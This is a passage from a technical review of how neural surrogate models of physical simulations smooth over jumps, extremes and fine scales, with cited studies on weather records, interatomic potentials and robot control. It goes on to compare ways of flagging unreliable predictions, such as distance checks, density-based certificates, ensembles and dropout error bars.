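On the toy curve, the surrogate is exactly right over 86% of the range from 0 to 1. Its average absolute error over the whole range is 0.065 and its R² is about 0.93, in line with the scores above 0.91 that Verrinder and Markham reported for their laser surrogate. A developer can't tell from either figure that the surrogate is wrong by 1.0 throughout the dip. If the developer tests it on 20 randomly chosen points, there is a 44% chance that none of them falls in the dip, in which case R² would typically be about 0.985.

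The error can matter far more for quantities that depend on slopes, such as heat flow, stress and drag. On the ramp, the toy surrogate's slope is 11 where the true slope is 1. For a field made of waves, the squared error weights errors of the same size equally at every frequency, but the squared error of the slope weights them by k², where k is the number of cycles. An error in a 100-cycle wave therefore counts 10,000 times as much as an equal error in a one-cycle wave. Duraisamy concludes that a surrogate can have a very low average error and still misrepresent the physics that matters.

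He also argues that many published successes come from easy problems, in which the output varies smoothly with a few parameters and a polynomial or another classical approximation would do as well. He suggests running such a method with similar computational effort. If it matches the neural surrogate, the benchmark has only tested interpolation.

Under spectral bias, poorly learned fine scales can contain too much variation as well as too little, as Duraisamy's own closed-loop experiment shows. He trained a Fourier neural operator on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a simple model of chaotic behaviour. Over three test runs, the average error in the energy of the coarse and medium scales was between 7% and 53% of the true energy. At the finest scales, the surrogate left a faint residue of noise, and the error was around 100 million times the true energy, mainly because the true solution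 has almost no energy there. Duraisamy found that the residue also affected overall energy statistics.

Smoothing does little harm when the true answer is smooth. Duraisamy's examples are steady-state problems, diffusion-dominated problems, and short forecasts from smooth starting conditions. He puts medium-range weather forecasting in a similar category. The training data are already smoothed to a 25-kilometre grid, and a small error doubles only three to five times over ten days. The usual score also gives most weight to large-scale patterns, so a forecast with no medium-sized features could score very well.

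Duraisamy places the rotating detonation engine, in which a combustion wave circles continuously around a ring-shaped chamber, at the other extreme. A run lasts at least ten thousand times longer than small errors take to grow substantially, and whether the engine keeps running depends on reactions at the scales that a surrogate smooths away. He argues this from time scales and did not test a surrogate of such an engine.

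### Record-breaking weather

An average score can hide errors on extremes because extremes are rare. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares neural weather models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The neural models were trained on a reconstruction of past weather, so the reference here is the observed record rather than a simulator. For each location and calendar month, Zhang and colleagues took the highest and lowest values from 1979 to 2017 and looked for later values that broke them. They counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020.

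Most of the neural models had smaller errors than HRES over all the data, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking weather at almost every forecast length. The neural models forecast temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and their error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap on the predictions at each location and attribute it to the networks' inability to extrapolate.

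Biegert, Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to averaging. They ran four models on the same 708 starting times in 2022 and counted how often each one predicted a record. The heat figures below combine forecasts from 1 to 10 days ahead.

| Model | Type | Records missed | Records forecast per record observed | Forecast records that did not occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | Physics-based | 47% | 1.52 | 65% |
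| GraphCast | Neural | 70% | 0.60 | 50% |
| Aurora | Neural | 73% | 0.38 | 29% |
| Pangu-Weather | Neural | 82% | 0.37 | 50% |

The neural models forecast too few heat records and HRES forecast too many, so which model scores best depends on how the score treats false alarms. HRES generally did better on a score computed only on days when a record occurred, which ignores false alarms. The neural models did better at longer forecast lengths on a score that covers every day and penalises false alarms more heavily than misses.

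Biegert and colleagues also split each model's score into two parts, one for how well its forecasts distinguish record days from ordinary ones and one for how far the forecast values are from the right size. The models were similar on the first part and differed mainly on the second. This fits a surrogate that averages, since its forecast is higher when a record is likely but still falls short of the record. However, Zhang and colleagues, who used data from a different year, found that HRES also distinguished record days better than GraphCast at every threshold they tried.

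If averaging is the main cause, neural models that return a range of possible outcomes should do better. Two studies from October 2026 found that they do. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026), such models missed far fewer heat records than the European centre's physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. *Beyond the record* (2026) found that they outperformed leading physics-based systems on most variables and forecast lengths it examined, even beyond local historical records. These results make it unlikely that neural weather models have a general inability to forecast beyond past extremes. It is still unclear how much of the soft cap in the single-forecast models came from averaging, because the two kinds of model also differ in other ways.

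### Softened forces between atoms

A machine-learned interatomic potential predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one. Its reference simulator is usually density functional theory (DFT), a slow quantum-mechanical calculation. Stable arrangements lie at the bottom of valleys in the energy landscape, and an atom moving through a crystal has to cross a ridge between valleys.

Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, found that three widely used potentials, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0, made the energy landscape too shallow. They simulated 1,000 compounds at 1,000 kelvin to move the atoms out of their resting positions, then plotted the predicted forces against the DFT forces. A slope of 1 would mean no systematic error, but for all three potentials the slope was below 1 in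 more than 90% of the compounds. The highest vibration frequency was also too low in more than 90% of a separate set of 229 materials.

Deng and colleagues then examined 470 paths that a magnesium ion could take through a crystal. The potentials mostly underestimated the height of the ridge, with average absolute errors of 0.30 to 0.49 electronvolts. The rate at which ions cross a ridge depends exponentially on its height, so at room temperature a ridge that is 0.30 electronvolts too low makes the predicted rate about 100,000 times too high.

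They trace the softening to the training data, most of which came from atomic arrangements near an energy minimum, leaving too few samples in the region that matters. The error was so regular that a correction factor from a single DFT calculation removed much of it.

More recent potentials soften less. *MP-ALOE* (2025) moved every atom in 1,000 structures by 5% of the average distance between atoms, and the potentials it trained on two newer datasets seemed free of the systematic error. *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation* (2026) found that the ratio of predicted to true force on high-energy structures was 98% for its largest models and 86% for a small one. Larger datasets with more high-energy structures reduced the softening, but model size mattered more in its comparison. A shortage of samples therefore probably explains only part of the softening.

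The reference data can also contain a jump of their own. *UniFFBench* (2025) describes training sets that combine DFT results calculated with and without a correction for certain materials. The two sets of energies lie on separate surfaces, and a potential trained on both has to connect them. This creates a steep rise in energy that pushes atoms apart where no such force exists. *UniFFBench* also found that a potential can predict forces accurately but mispredict how quickly they change, which determines the material's stiffness.

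### Smoothing on purpose

Some developers deliberately smooth a surrogate to help it guide a search. On the toy curve, the true slope is 1 on both sides of 0.55, so the slope does not show an optimiser that a small step to the right would raise y by 1. The surrogate's ramp has a slope of 11, which makes the rise detectable.

*Learning Legged MPC with Smooth Neural Surrogates* (Moore, Lee and Chen, 2026) applies this idea to a four-legged robot. The robot's controller uses model predictive control (MPC), which simulates a short stretch of the future, adjusts the planned movements to reduce a penalty, and repeats this as the robot moves. The forces change abruptly each time a foot hits the ground. A standard network reproduces these changes and adds false bumps of its own, so the planner follows erratic slopes.

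One training method limits how steep a network can be. A function has Lipschitz constant c if its output never changes by more than c times the change in its input. For a network of simple layers, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on c, and the method penalises the network during training when that product exceeds a chosen budget. Limiting the toy surrogate's slope to 5 would make its ramp across the jump at least 0.25 wide instead of 0.1.

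On tasks that standard networks handled reasonably well, the smooth network typically reduced the cost by 10–50%. On tasks where standard networks failed, the robot went from no successes in five attempts to five in five, and the cost fell by a factor of 2 to 50. Part of the gain came from also changing the loss function to give less weight to rare large errors.

Moderate smoothness worked best. A very tight smoothness limit slowed learning, and a loose one led to models that produced poor plans even though their prediction errors were competitive. Moore and colleagues accept some loss of physical accuracy to get better plans. An engineer using the same network to look up the peak force on a foot would get too low a value. With query access alone, a user can sometimes detect that the model has smoothed out an impact by comparing one long time step with two steps half as long.

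## Does distance from the training data show which predictions to distrust?

A distance-based detector scores each query by how far its input lies from the surrogate's training inputs. It needs those inputs, or at least a summary such as the minimum and maximum of each input variable, but not the surrogate's weights or new runs of the reference simulator.

### Ways to measure distance

The simplest method is a range check, which flags a query if any input lies outside that input's range in the training data. The check takes almost no computation, and a developer can publish the limits while keeping the data private. But it accepts every query inside the box formed by those limits, and the data may fill very little of that box. If the training inputs fill a ball in 12 dimensions, the ball takes up only 0.03% of the smallest box around it.

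When inputs are correlated, much of the box defined by their ranges can be empty, even in two dimensions. Suppose a surrogate's two inputs each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Most training points then lie close to the diagonal on which the two inputs are equal. The queries (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) both pass the range checks, because 1.5 and −1.5 are ordinary values for either input. But there is plenty of training data around the first query and almost none around the second, because a high value of one input rarely occurs with a low value of the other.

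A convex hull check rejects the second query. The hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the training inputs. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A query x lies inside if it is a weighted average of training inputs, x = Σ λᵢxᵢ, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, and a standard linear-programming solver can decide whether such weights exist. Zhu and Burer (2024), in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, study hulls as limits on an optimiser's search that keep it from choosing designs far from the data. They point out that the hull adds variables and constraints to the optimisation problem, which becomes computationally demanding for large datasets.

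The hull covers everything between the outermost points, including any gaps in the data. In high dimensions it can instead exclude too much. Guérin and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that new images almost never fall inside the hull of the training images, even when they come from the same source, so a hull check on such data would flag nearly every query. Zhu and Burer describe an alternative called an isolation forest, which splits the data repeatedly until the points are separated from one another. Outliers need few splits, so a query that is separated after only a few is marked as unusual. Shi and colleagues compared six ways of limiting a search in 2022 and found the isolation forest generally the most accurate.

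A nearest-neighbour rule measures the distance from the query to the closest training point, so it can detect gaps in the training data. The distance depends on the units. Recording a length in millimetres instead of metres multiplies its contribution by 1,000, so developers usually rescale the inputs first. The rule also becomes less informative as the number of input variables grows, because almost every query is then far from the data. With 4,999 random designs and 12 parameters, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, the closest design to a new one typically lies about half a unit away or more.

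The Mahalanobis distance accounts for both the units and the correlations between inputs. For a query x it is

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)],

where μ is the mean of the training inputs and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each input varies and how the inputs vary together. With two inputs of mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the formula becomes

d² = (x₁² + x₂² − 2ρx₁x₂) / (1 − ρ²).

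The points (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) are both 2.1 units from the mean in a straight line, but their Mahalanobis distances d differ. With ρ = 0.9, d² is (4.5 − 4.05)/0.19 = 2.37 for the first point, so d is about 1.5. For the second, d² is (4.5 + 4.05)/0.19 = 45, so d is about 6.7. If the training inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, about 31% of them have a larger d than the first point, but only about one in six billion has a larger d than the second.

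The threshold has to rise with the number of inputs, because a typical familiar point lies at a distance of about the square root of that number. With 12 inputs this is about 3.5, so a threshold of 3 would reject most familiar queries. The formula also assumes that the data form a single cloud. If a surrogate is trained on two operating regimes, one input might cluster around −5 in the first and +5 in the second, each with a standard deviation of 1. The overall mean is 0, so a query at 0 gets the best possible score although there is almost no training data near it.

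Density models generalise this idea by estimating p(x), how densely the training data lie around x, and flagging queries where p(x) is low. The Mahalanobis distance d corresponds to the simplest such model, a single Gaussian, for which log p(x) is a constant minus d²/2. A sum of several Gaussians can represent separate clusters, and a neural network can learn more complicated shapes.

### Does unfamiliar mean wrong?

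Distance can predict error if both the system and the surrogate change gradually. Suppose the reference simulator S changes by at most L_S per unit of distance and the surrogate f by at most L_f. For a query x at distance r from a training input xᵢ,

|f(x) − S(x)| ≤ |f(xᵢ) − S(xᵢ)| + (L_f + L_S) r.

A surrogate that is accurate at xᵢ must therefore be fairly accurate close to it. This only sets an upper limit on the error, so a distant prediction may still be right. If S has a jump, no finite L_S exists, and the surrogate can be badly wrong even very close to xᵢ.

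The toy curve from the previous section shows both problems. Its 11 samples are 0.1 apart, from 0 to 1.0.

| Query x | Distance to the nearest sample | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 1.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1.30 | 0.30 | 2.0 |

A nearest-neighbour rule with a threshold of 0.2 flags x = 1.3 but misses the errors at x = 0.25 and x = 0.54. No threshold can separate x = 0.25, where the surrogate is wrong by 1.0, from x = 0.35, where it is exact, because both are equally far from the nearest sample. A threshold just below 0.04 would catch both errors inside the sampled range, but it would also flag a fifth of all queries between 0 and 1. The surrogate is correct on four-fifths of the flagged queries.

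Wade and Teferra (2026), in *A numerical study into neural network surrogate model performance for uncertainty propagation*, tested whether unfamiliar inputs led to errors in a heat-flow problem. Their surrogates predict the temperature across a flat region heated by an uneven source. A strongly nonlinear formula computes the source from four random numbers between −3 and 3, so a few combinations produce much hotter spots than the rest. They focused on a network trained to satisfy the heat equation on 400 samples, and checked its predictions on 1,500 others against a reference finite-element solver, which divides the region into small cells.

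The study classed a test case as an outlier if its four input numbers lay outside the convex hull of the training inputs, or if the predicted peak temperature was higher than any the network had predicted for its training cases. Cases with predicted peaks above the training range consistently had large errors, the worst being 15.6 times the mean error, but cases with inputs outside the hull did not necessarily have large errors. The other two networks in the study, one of them trained only on solver results, showed the same pattern.

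The hull probably treats the inputs too equally. The four numbers have different weights in the heat source, so an input can lie outside the hull because of a number that hardly affects the temperature. The output check uses the quantity the user cares about, and it can work even if the surrogate predicts only part of the rise above the training range. In one case the true peak was 17 kelvin above the highest temperature in the training data, and the network's prediction was only 5.7 kelvin above it, which was still enough to raise the alarm.

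A check on outputs can miss the wrong answers that random forests and Gaussian processes give far from their data, as the x² example showed. It would also miss the dip in the toy curve, where the wrong prediction of 0.25 is an ordinary value. Wade and Teferra studied one equation, in which stronger heating always produces higher temperatures. They present the pattern in scatter plots and don't report what share of bad predictions the check catches.

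Wade and Teferra's results also suggest that flagged cases could be useful as training data. On the milder of their two heat sources, the network's largest test error fell from 61 kelvin with 100 training samples to 10 kelvin with 300, but did not improve with 400. The last 100 samples were drawn at random, and none had a hotter peak than the hottest already in the set. Instead of sampling at random, they propose running the solver on cases with unusually high predicted peaks and adding those to the training data.

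Guérin and colleagues (AAAI 2023) argued that detectors should be judged by the errors they catch, and supported this with tests on image classifiers. They paired each of three image datasets with nine sets of unfamiliar images and ran two networks on every pair. The unfamiliar images included new kinds of object, blurred or brightened pictures, and images deliberately altered to fool the network. Because they knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a detector that identified them perfectly.

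Even this perfect detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most cases. It did best on new kinds of object, which the classifier always gets wrong. On the other two kinds of unfamiliar image, it did worse and also rejected many correct answers.

The share of errors that a detector of unfamiliar inputs catches depends on how often such inputs occur. Suppose a model gets 5% of familiar inputs wrong and every unfamiliar input wrong. In a test with 10,000 of each, a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs catches 10,000 of the 10,500 errors, or 95%. With 10,000 familiar inputs and only 100 unfamiliar ones, it catches 100 of 600, or 17%. A benchmark with many unfamiliar inputs can make such a detector look far more useful than it would be in normal operation.

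The ranking of detectors also changed with the scoring method. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors, including the Mahalanobis distance and a range check called Outside-the-Box, both applied to the network's internal features instead of its inputs. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors, but it had no such lead when they scored the detectors on finding unfamiliar images. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) later adopted the error-based standard, counting a detector as good if it rejects incorrect predictions and accepts correct ones, wherever the inputs come from. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) still treats unfamiliarity as only a rough proxy for error.

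In the same experiments, removing misclassified training images before fitting Outside-the-Box gave a small but consistent improvement. The average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, while the share of alarms that were correct stayed at about 68%. One network had misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and many of these were outliers that enlarged the region the detector accepted as safe. The equivalent for a surrogate would be to remove training runs on which its error exceeds the user's tolerance before computing ranges or distances.

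### Mapping the reliable region without the training data

A user who cannot see the training data cannot measure distance from it, but may be able to find out by experiment where the surrogate is accurate. Shah (2021), in *Competence region estimation for black-box surrogate models*, calls this area the competence region. He addresses the case where organisations reuse one another's surrogates but the developer wants to keep the training data confidential. The paper is a one-page abstract and reports no experiments.

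Shah distinguishes cases by how many true answers the user can obtain. If a simulator can supply as many as needed, he proposes a simple algorithm inspired by trust-region optimisation. A trust-region optimiser relies on an approximate model only within a limited area around its current point, and it enlarges that area when the model's predictions prove accurate and shrinks it when they do not. A competence search could grow a region in the same way around a design on which the surrogate and simulator agree. Shah also plans to cover users who can run the simulator only a limited number of times, and users who have no simulator runs but whose surrogate returns an uncertainty with each prediction.

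The number of simulator runs required limits this approach. Verrinder and Markham's simulator takes 20 seconds per design, so testing each of the 12 parameters separately at its low and high values would take 24 runs, or eight minutes. Testing every combination of low and high values would take 4,096 runs, or about 23 hours, and would still leave the interior of the region unchecked. On the toy curve, a search that grew outwards from x = 0.1 in steps of 0.1 would miss the dip.

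### Scoring the input and the prediction together

Wade and Teferra's result suggests that a detector should examine the prediction as well as the input. Zhu and Burer do this with a convex hull. They represent each training example as a point containing its input, its true output and the value the optimiser is trying to minimise, and draw the hull around the examples that meet the design's constraints. The optimiser may choose only designs whose inputs and predicted outputs together lie inside the hull.

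Suppose a surrogate of y = x², trained on many points between 0 and 1, returned 0.1 at x = 0.5, where the true value is 0.25. Separate range checks on x and y would accept this prediction, because both values are within range. The joint hull would exclude it, because the point (0.5, 0.1) lies below the curve. But the joint hull would wrongly accept a prediction of 0.4, because that point lies between the curve and the straight line joining its ends. On test problems with known answers, Zhu and Burer found that the joint hull usually gave better agreement between predicted and true values at the chosen optimum than existing methods, and did not take significantly longer than the ordinary hull.

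Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, use a density model instead of a hull. Their score, which they call a certificate, is the estimated joint density of the input and the surrogate's prediction for it, p(x, y_pred). The work later appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. The logarithm of the joint density splits into two parts:

log p(x, y_pred) = log p(x) + log p(y_pred | x).

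The first part measures how common the input is. The second measures how well the prediction fits the outputs for similar inputs, and it tends to be low where the output is hard to predict.

A one-dimensional example shows why the second part matters. Raonić and colleagues trained a network on 5,000 points from a function that varies slowly for x below 0 and oscillates rapidly above 0. The points were spread evenly, so p(x) is the same on both sides and can't show where the error is larger. The network learned the slow half well but returned roughly the average value on the rapid half, which is erroneous smoothness. The joint density is high in the slow half, where the training pairs lie along a thin curve, and low in the rapid half, where the curve oscillates so often that the pairs nearly fill a rectangle.

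They also give a mathematical motivation. If ε is the surrogate's average error over the training distribution, Chebyshev's inequality limits how often the error can be much larger. With ε = 0.0001, for example, the error exceeds 0.01 on at most 1% of familiar cases. Assuming that the density never exceeds 1, they derive a bound that holds with high probability:

log(error) ≤ α log ε − log p(x, y_pred) + a small correction,

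where α is a constant between 0 and 1. The permitted error grows as the density falls. But the probabilities apply only to cases drawn from the training distribution, so the bound does not cover unfamiliar inputs. It is also looser than the Chebyshev bound it started from, because −log p is never negative under their assumption. Raonić and colleagues call the relation heuristic and rely on their experiments.

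#### How the score is computed

The density comes from a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. Developers add random noise of varying strength to the training pairs z = (x, y) and train a network to remove it. A standard formula converts the network's output into s(z; t), the direction in which the density of the noisy data rises fastest at noise level t. The equation

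dz/dt = −½ σₜ² s(z; t),

where σₜ sets the noise level, then carries any pair smoothly from the data to a Gaussian cloud of pure noise, whose density has a known formula.

The original density follows from how much the flow stretches the space around the pair on the way. If it spreads a small neighbourhood to ten times its volume, the original density was ten times the density at the end point. Adding up these changes along the path gives

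log p₀(z(0)) = log p_T(z(T)) − ∫₀ᵀ ½ σₜ² (∇ · s)(z(t); t) dt,

where ∇ · s, the divergence of s, determines how fast neighbouring paths spread apart or draw together. Computing it exactly is expensive for a large field, so Raonić and colleagues estimate it with random probes.

To use the method, a developer:

1. trains the diffusion model on the surrogate's training inputs and true outputs;
2. scores a small number of training examples (32 in the main tests), using the surrogate's prediction for each as y_pred;
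3. sets the threshold at the median of those scores minus 1.5 standard deviations;
4. scores each new query together with its prediction, and flags it if the score is below the threshold.

If the scores on familiar cases followed a Gaussian distribution, this threshold would flag about 7% of them. The method needs the training pairs, but not the surrogate's weights or the true answers for new queries.

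#### What the tests found

In the wave-equation test, a surrogate predicts how a two-dimensional wave pattern will look after a fixed time. Raonić and colleagues trained a surrogate on 1,000 starting patterns, each made of sine waves, then tested it on patterns from wider ranges of two parameters, the number of waves and how much weaker the finer ones are.

Their main fluid test used the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern viscous flow. They trained the surrogate on a mixture of three families of flow and tested it on those and three others. In a second fluid test, they trained it on a single family whose starting state is a patchwork of squares with different amounts of spin. For humidity, they trained a surrogate on South American records from 2016 to 2021, then forecast 12 hours ahead in 2023 for South America, Australia and Oceania, Africa and Asia.

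They counted a prediction as bad if its error exceeded the 95th percentile of errors on the familiar examples. The table gives their results per 1,000 test predictions.

| Test | Correct decisions | Bad predictions passed | Good predictions flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave equation | 855 | 40 | 105 | 0.936 |
| Navier–Stokes, mixture | 947 | 9 | 44 | 0.992 |
| Navier–Stokes, patchwork | 994 | 1 | 5 | 0.999 |
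| Humidity | 956 | 34 | 10 | 0.992 |

The mixture test is the most informative because familiarity did not predict accuracy in it. The surrogate had been trained on flows built from sine waves, but that family needs far more training data than it received, and the errors stayed large. The surrogate predicted patchwork flows well even though it had never seen them. In the examples that Raonić and colleagues print, the error was 0.451 for a sine flow and 0.020 for a patchwork flow. The joint score flagged the sine flow and accepted the patchwork flow. A score based on p(x) alone ranked the sine flows as the most familiar of all, and its decisions were right only 40% of the time, compared with 95% for the joint score.

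Raonić and colleagues calibrated the threshold for this test on only two of the three training families, though. They left out the sine flows, which they knew the surrogate predicted badly. Including them would have lowered the threshold and let more bad predictions through. A developer who calibrates on all the training data without checking the errors would not know to leave such cases out.

Other scores computed from the same diffusion model, such as one based on how sharply the path to pure noise bends, did slightly better on the wave and humidity tests, but their accuracy fell to about 79% on the mixture. Scoring the pair therefore mattered in every case, while using the likelihood as the score mattered mainly when the training data were varied.

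In the humidity test, most forecasts for Australia and Oceania and all forecasts for Africa and Asia fell below the threshold, while forecasts for South America scored highly. Yet Raonić and colleagues remark that the predicted fields were too smooth and lacked fine detail, which they attribute to missing information such as wind and pressure. The score did not reflect this fault. The threshold comes from the surrogate's own predictions on familiar cases, so smoothing that affects all of them is part of the baseline.

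The method should do better where smoothing is local. On a densely sampled version of the toy curve, the training pairs near the jump lie on two separate lines, y = x and y = x + 1. A surrogate that bridges the jump returns 0.94 at x = 0.54. This point lies between the lines, where the joint density is low, so the method can flag it, whereas an input-distance check would not. The method would still miss the dip if no training sample fell in it, because the wrong prediction would lie exactly on the line the diffusion model had learned.

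#### Cost and failures

On one high-end graphics card, scoring a wave prediction takes 0.21 seconds with 32 random probes and 0.02 seconds with two, at almost the same accuracy. Screening a million such predictions would take more than five hours even with two probes. The developer must also train the diffusion model fully. In the wave test, its scores had little connection with the errors early in training and tracked them clearly only towards the end of 500 passes through the data.

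Lowering the threshold lets more bad predictions through but flags fewer good ones. On the wave test, a threshold one standard deviation below the median let 19 bad predictions per 1,000 through and flagged 154 good ones. A threshold two standard deviations below the median let 69 bad ones through and flagged 66 good ones. Calibrating on only four examples made the detector flag many more queries than it needed to.

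A developer with about 64 true answers from the new conditions can also fit a curve that converts the score into an estimated error. For a wave prediction with a true error of 0.227, the estimate was 0.21 ± 0.02. For the sine flow, with a true error of 0.451, it was 0.578 ± 0.022, well outside the stated margin. The margin covers about three-quarters of cases, so it isn't a firm limit.

Scores for different surrogates are not comparable, so they cannot be used to choose between surrogates. Raonić and colleagues used one diffusion model to score several surrogates of the wave equation, and low scores coincided with large errors for each one. But one surrogate had higher scores than two others and also larger errors.

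Density models can also give higher scores to simple answers. Raonić and colleagues trained a diffusion model on photographs of animals and vehicles together with their labels, then gave it photographs of house numbers, which the classifier always labels wrongly. The house numbers scored higher than the familiar photographs, probably because background pixels dominated the density estimate. When the researchers added noise to the label according to the classifier's uncertainty, the house numbers no longer scored higher, but the two sets of scores still overlapped.

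The same weakness appeared in brain scans, where the surrogate had to mark the tumour. Without a correction for the background, many of the highest-scoring predictions marked no tumour when one was present. Most pixels in the training masks are tumour-free, so an empty mask looks typical. Adding noise to the background of the training scans largely corrected this, but the detector still made the wrong decision on about a quarter of the scans. If a simulated field is quiet almost everywhere, a surrogate that omits a small front or hot spot could score well for the same reason.

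## Do a surrogate's own error bars warn of a bad prediction?

The density scores above require training a separate model. Many surrogates can instead estimate their own error, and a user can flag any query whose error bar is wide. This only works if the bars are wider where the errors are larger, which good coverage (the share of error bars that contain the true answer) doesn't guarantee. A surrogate that attaches ±0.2 to every prediction may have exactly the 90% coverage its developer promises, but because the bars all have the same width, they can't separate good predictions from bad ones, and their AUROC as a detector is 0.5.

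Developers have several ways to produce an error bar.

| Method | Source of the error bar | What it requires | Work per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | A formula for the variance | The training inputs, which the fitted model contains | One evaluation |
| Ensemble | Disagreement among separately trained networks | Several training runs | One pass per network |
| Dropout at prediction time | Disagreement among passes with random parts switched off | The weights of a network with dropout layers | Often dozens of passes |
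| Evidential network | A distribution that the network outputs | Training with a special loss function | One pass |
| Split conformal prediction | The surrogate's errors on past cases | True answers for those cases | One pass |

If users can only query the surrogate, conformal prediction is the only one of these methods they can apply themselves, and they also need a way to get true answers. The other methods work on a black box only if its developer built them in.

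### Gaussian-process variance

A Gaussian process computes a variance along with each prediction:

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ k(X, x).

The first term is the variance before the process has any data, and the second is the reduction due to the training inputs X. With the common squared-exponential kernel and a single training point at distance r, the variance is a fraction 1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²) of its value without data, where ℓ is the length scale. This fraction is 22% at half a length scale from the training point, 63% at one and 98% at two.

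The training outputs don't appear in the variance formula. They affect the variance only through the kernel settings, which the developer usually fits once for the whole input range. The error bar is therefore another measure of distance from the data. Like the nearest-neighbour rule, it can't distinguish the dip that all the toy curve's samples missed from the stretch beside it, where the surrogate is accurate.

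For large fields, developers often attach a Gaussian process to the end of a neural network, which then measures distance between the network's internal features instead of the raw inputs. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* that the variance stays small if the network gives an unfamiliar shape the same features as a familiar one.

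Researchers at NVIDIA trained surrogates of this kind on the airflow around fastback cars and tested them on notchbacks and estates. The variance grew around the rear of the car, where the new bodies differ, and most strongly on estates. The average error in surface pressure also rose, from 22.5% on fastbacks to 27.8% on estates. An ensemble and a dropout network, tested on the same cars, also generally gave higher uncertainty where errors were larger. Which method was best depended on the dataset and the property measured.

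Engineers often need an error bar on a total, such as drag, which can't be determined from the error bars at separate points alone. Suppose the error at each of 10,000 surface points has the same standard deviation. The average error has a standard deviation 100 times smaller if the errors are independent, but no smaller if they are perfectly correlated. An ensemble can avoid this problem by computing the drag from each member's complete field and taking the spread of those values.

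### Ensembles and dropout

An ensemble is a set of networks, usually with the same architecture, that start from different random weights and see the training examples in a different order. The user takes the average of their predictions as the answer and the standard deviation as the error bar. If f̄ is the average prediction and y the true answer, the members' average squared error splits into two parts:

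average of (fₘ − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + variance among the members.

The spread measures only the second part. Any error that all the members share is in the first part, which nobody can compute without the true answer.

On the toy curve, the samples on either side of the dip lie on the line y = x, so every member of an ensemble predicts about 0.25 at x = 0.25. The true value is −0.75, so the members share an error of about 1.0 while their spread is close to zero. Giving each member a different subset of the samples would not help, because the remaining samples near the dip would still lie on the same line. It would help at the jump, where the members would disagree and so give a useful warning. At x = 0.54, where the true value is 0.54, joining all the samples with straight lines gives 0.94, leaving out the sample at x = 0.5 gives 1.24, and leaving out the one at x = 0.6 gives 0.74. At x = 1.3,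 beyond the last sample, the members would agree again, but their predictions would be wrong by 2.0.

Real networks bend a little between samples, so their spread would not be exactly zero, but nothing in the training data would make any of them predict the dip.

*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (Chavare, 2026) reports shared errors of this kind in a surrogate for a steel bumper beam hitting a barrier. Chavare trained ten networks on 85 simulated crashes with different metal thicknesses and tested them on five more. If the error bars were accurate, the true movement of one point on the beam's front face would fall within two standard deviations of the ensemble's average about 95% of the time. It did so 42% of the time on average across the test crashes, and only 5% and 6% of the time in two of them. Nine of the ten networks had reached almost the same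 solution, with the same bias.

The badly trained tenth network produced most of the spread. If nine members agree exactly and the tenth differs from them by d, the standard deviation is 0.3d, so a band of two standard deviations either side of the mean is 1.2d wide. In the three crashes with the best coverage, 65–67%, the band was 10–11 millimetres wide. One network about 9 millimetres from the rest would produce a band of that width.

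Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units on each pass. Developers normally use it only in training, but if it stays on at prediction time, repeated passes give different answers, and their spread serves as an error bar. The error bar depends on the dropout rate, the chance that a unit is switched off. Chavare used concrete dropout, in which the network learns a separate rate for each layer during training, and the rates settled between 8% and 14%. With 50 passes per prediction, the error bars contained the true movement at every time step of all five crashes.

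The dropout bands were wider than the ensemble's, averaging 13.75 millimetres against 7.65, and the dropout network was less accurate, with an error of 4.5% against 2.9%. The dropout bands' perfect coverage against a 95% target also suggests that they were somewhat too wide. They gave only a weak warning of which crashes were hard to predict. Chavare notes that the widest band went with the least accurate prediction, but across the five crashes the rank correlation between band width and error is only 0.2. For the ensemble it is 0.7, although the badly trained network probably raised both its spread and its error in the same crashes. Five crashes and one point on the beam are too little data to settle which method better ranks crashes by difficulty, but they do show that the method with better coverage isn't necessarily the better detector.

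Whether an ensemble's spread tracks its error also depends on the architecture. *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry* (2026) compares fully connected networks with latent-evolution models, which compress the chemical state and step the compressed version forward in time. The correlation between spread and error was above 0.5 for every fully connected ensemble and below 0.5 for every latent-evolution ensemble. On the interstellar-cloud datasets, it was close to zero for the latent-evolution models. One explanation the paper offers is that members of a latent-evolution ensemble agree more closely with one another.

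### Evidential networks and a test on three shifted flows

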